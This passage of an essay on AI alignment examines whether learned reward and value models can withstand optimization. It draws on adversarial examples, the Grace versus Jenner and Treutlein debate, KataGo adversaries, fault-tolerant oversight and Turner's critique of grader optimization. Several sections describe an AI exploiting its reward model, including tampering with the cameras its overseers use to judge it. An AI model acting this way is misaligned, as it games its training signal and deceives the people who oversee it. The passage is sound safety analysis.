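With Gaussian noise, the search favours overrated plans, as step 3 predicts, but the chosen plan is still nearly as good as the best one. The scorer with rare errors is far more accurate on average, and a test on 1000 random plans would miss its flaw 99% of the time. But about ten of the million plans have the extra 10 in their scores, and the search always picks one of them. If these plans were also worse than average, the chosen plan could have negative value.

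Adversarial examples are errors of this rare, large kind, which is the main reason to take the image results seriously here.

### Learning faces and maximizing a face score

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), questions whether the errors in learned human values would be large. She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI with every human value except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that this example removes a whole component of value, whereas a model trained on plenty of data makes smaller mistakes.

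She compares human values to human faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so one could call faces fragile too, but image generators don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces, which she says she did not cherry-pick, though she says she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and she thinks someone writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake by leaving out boredom. If an AI learned her values as well as generators have learned faces, she finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does.

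Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that generators learn faces well. They object that a generator only draws new samples from a distribution for which it has examples, and there are no examples of superhuman plans to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to maximize the score of a network that recognizes faces, but they say the image such a network rates "faciest" is not a face.

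They also agree with Grace that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of an outcome and U′ the learned one, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome according to U and s′ the best according to U′, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε,

so optimizing the learned value loses at most 2ε. The trouble comes when U′ is nearly right in most situations and very wrong in a few. In their example, an AI tampers with the sensors through which people watch it, and a reward learned from those people's approval is high even though things have gone badly.

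Grace claims that learned values would be close to human ones, but generated faces show only that a model can be close to its target on typical samples. She doesn't mention maximizing a face score, and her evidence doesn't show what would happen if one did. The image results support Jenner and Treutlein for ordinary scorers, whose highest-scoring pictures are mostly noise. The results are less clear for robust scorers, since Santurkar and colleagues obtained many recognizable pictures by gradient ascent. In the model inversion attacks, searching for a high face-recognition score produced faces, but the search was limited to images that a face generator could produce.

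A defender of Grace could propose maximizing the generator's own density instead of a classifier's score. Setting a GAN's random input to zero, its most probable value, usually gives an ordinary face. In the two-Gaussian example, too, the density had a sensible maximum and the classifier's score had none. But the most probable input needn't be typical. If pictures consist of Gaussian noise around mid-grey, the most probable picture is plain grey, and practically no sample looks like that. More importantly, a probable plan resembles past plans, while people would use a powerful AI to find better ones.

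### Is robust vision a small version of alignment?

Fort (2024), in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, argues that teaching a network to recognize objects and teaching it human values are the same kind of problem. People can recognize a tortoise but can't state the rule they use, so engineers convey it to a network through labelled examples. Developers would have to convey human values just as indirectly. In both cases the learned function agrees with people on typical inputs, but an active search could find exceptions that ordinary tests miss.

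Fort emphasizes that in high dimensions, failures can be extremely rare and extremely numerous at once. For example, if we randomly change each of the linear scorer's 150,528 inputs up or down by one brightness level, the chance of raising the score by 2.95, enough to take a class from 5% to 50%, is less than 1 in 10^8500. Yet more than 10^36,000 of the possible patterns of changes raise the score that much, and the gradient leads directly to one of them.

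Fort considers vision an easier problem than alignment, with good benchmarks, and says it has to be solved first. He doesn't expect adversarial training to solve it, because he sees the method as patching mistakes one at a time. That seems too harsh. The best robust networks withstand standard attacks on most new photographs, which they couldn't do if adversarial training removed only the particular mistakes it had found. Fort's own alternative, the multi-resolution ensemble, lost much of its apparent robustness when Zhang and colleagues attacked it properly.

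Fort also takes human vision as evidence that a better solution exists, since he believes no small change to an image would make people see a cat as a rocket. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments complicate this, because people usually reported a different animal after visible but modest changes.

Salvatore and colleagues likewise call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment, and warn that alignment may be even harder. They argue that an aligned system would have to behave well over an exponentially large space of images and texts, and a decade of work hasn't produced correct perception even over images alone. But the size of the space can't be the whole difficulty. A simple circuit can correctly add any of the roughly 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers because its rule is right for every pair. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements of accepted inputs suggest that image networks haven't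 learned such a rule. We can only guess whether a model of human values would come closer.

Even so, the history of the field is discouraging. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini presented it to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Fort quotes him as saying elsewhere that his field wrote over 9000 papers in ten years and got nowhere.

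### How much depends on a robust reward model?

In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, examined which alignment approaches would fail if learned scorers stayed exploitable. They distinguished the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. They then rated the risk that the main system would exploit the helper, and described these ratings as subjective.

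| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

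The main system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper when the helper's output is the training signal, because doing so directly improves the main system's score. Imitation has no such score to inflate, but it reaches roughly human performance at best.

Gleave and colleagues doubt that more capable scorers will be robust without special effort, because of their experiments with KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, since the program trains to beat adversaries. The experiments cover only one game, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the result may not generalize.

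They consider robustness worth improving but put more hope in fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when the helpers have flaws. One method limits how hard the system optimizes. Suppose a model that imitates people produces a disastrous plan one time in a million. If the system draws 50 plans from that model and takes the one with the highest reward, the chance of a disastrous choice is at most 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, however wrong the reward model's scores are. Searching for the highest reward without such a limit offers no such guarantee.

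In another method, the main system trains on the current reward model, then people judge its outputs and developers correct the reward model. The developers return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and train it again on the corrected reward model. This method can tolerate each trick fooling the reward model once, but not repeatedly, and the final system never receives a reward for tricks that people caught.

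A reader objected in the comments that ordinary training with human feedback already has much of this tolerance. If people keep supplying new judgements, the reward model only has to be accurate for what the main system currently produces. Poor robustness would then mean that training needs more human judgements, and larger models seem to need fewer. Experiments by Mao and colleagues, who kept correcting an image reward during training, partly support this. The reply was that the number of judgements could grow exponentially if people had to correct most adversarial examples separately. Explicit adversarial training still leaves models vulnerable, so there is little reason to expect the occasional corrections in human feedback to do better.

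### Doing without an unfoolable grader

Alex Turner objects to step 2 of the argument. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He is criticizing designs in which an AI's only aim is to find plans that some grader rates highly. Such an AI has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, and Turner expects a sufficiently capable one to find them.

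He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She might raise a boy who wants to work hard, or one who wants only to carry out plans that she would rate highly. At first the two behave alike. As the second boy gets smarter, he notices what else affects her ratings, such as her crush on his gym teacher, and makes plans that exploit it. The first boy has no reason to look for such plans, because they don't involve working hard.

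Turner adds that a capable enough search would fool a grader of almost any goal, even petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses. He takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the design, not in the complexity of human values. The image results partly support this view, since Goodfellow and colleagues' linear scorer failed badly even though it only had to tell 3s from 7s.

An AI built as Turner recommends still has to be trained, and it could learn the wrong thing if the reward used in training is exploitable. When Kim and Sim fine-tuned image generators on a reward model, gradient descent raised the reward at some cost to other measures of quality, even though an image generator doesn't make plans or aim for high grades. This doesn't refute Turner's criticism, which concerns how a finished AI makes decisions. His own sketch rewards a pre-trained model when it actually collects diamonds,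 which avoids grading plans in advance but requires somebody to recognize a diamond.

The AI might also learn a slightly different concept that includes things people wouldn't count as diamonds. It would then have no reason to avoid producing them. Turner answers that values needn't be exact to lead to good behaviour. For example, a pupil who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will probably both do well at school. That is reasonable for small differences between people, but he offers no experiment showing that training would produce differences that small.

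### Where plans differ from pictures

People can see at a glance that a speckled picture is not a fox, but they can't check a plan to reorganize a hospital system that way, so an exploited model of human values might go unnoticed. This makes the problem harder than the image results suggest. It also weakens the usual fix, adversarial training, which relies on knowing the correct label for each altered input. AI assistants could help people check a plan in parts, but Gleave and colleagues rate that approach as high-risk as well, because the assistants are also exploitable. Some failures would still be easy to catch, like the gibberish in the answers from Bukharin and colleagues' attacks.

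A second difference is that image researchers define robustness for small changes, whereas two plans may have almost nothing in common. Passing their tests would therefore be little evidence that a scorer is safe in a search over plans. Failure is more informative, because a search that can make large changes can also make small ones. A scorer that fails on small changes can't be safe in such a search unless something else, such as a generative prior, keeps the search away from the bad inputs.

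A model of human values might need to be reliable only about disasters, which would also lower the standard for plans. Gleave and colleagues imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and, when certain stickers are on road signs, 3 for circling the block. An attacker could make this car waste its passengers' time but not make it crash. Classification benchmarks don't measure this kind of reliability because they count every mistake equally.

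Adversarial training also can't correct a wrong target. Suppose a scorer takes two numbers as input, the true state of a factory and the state that its camera shows. In every training example, both are 2 when things are good and −2 when they are bad. A linear scorer with weights a and b has a margin of 2(a + b), and an L2 attack of size ε lowers it by ε√(a² + b²). For weights of a fixed length, the margin under attack is largest when a = b, so adversarial training gives the camera as much weight as the factory. If a plan then leaves the factory at −2 but makes the camera show 3, the scorer still rates the result as good. Robust training removed a coordinate that was always zero in the earlier example with weights (1, 3), but it keeps the camera coordinate here because that coordinate matched the factory's true state throughout training.

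Grace would reply that a slightly wrong target may be good enough. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different values after more reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. On her view, a future in which an AI with values in that range made the decisions would be no worse than one in which other people made them. Jenner and Treutlein answer that no acceptable values would allow sensor tampering, because presumably everyone would object to it if they knew. To teach a scorer to recognize tampering, developers would need examples in which the camera footage doesn't match what is happening in the factory, labelled by someone who had visited the factory.
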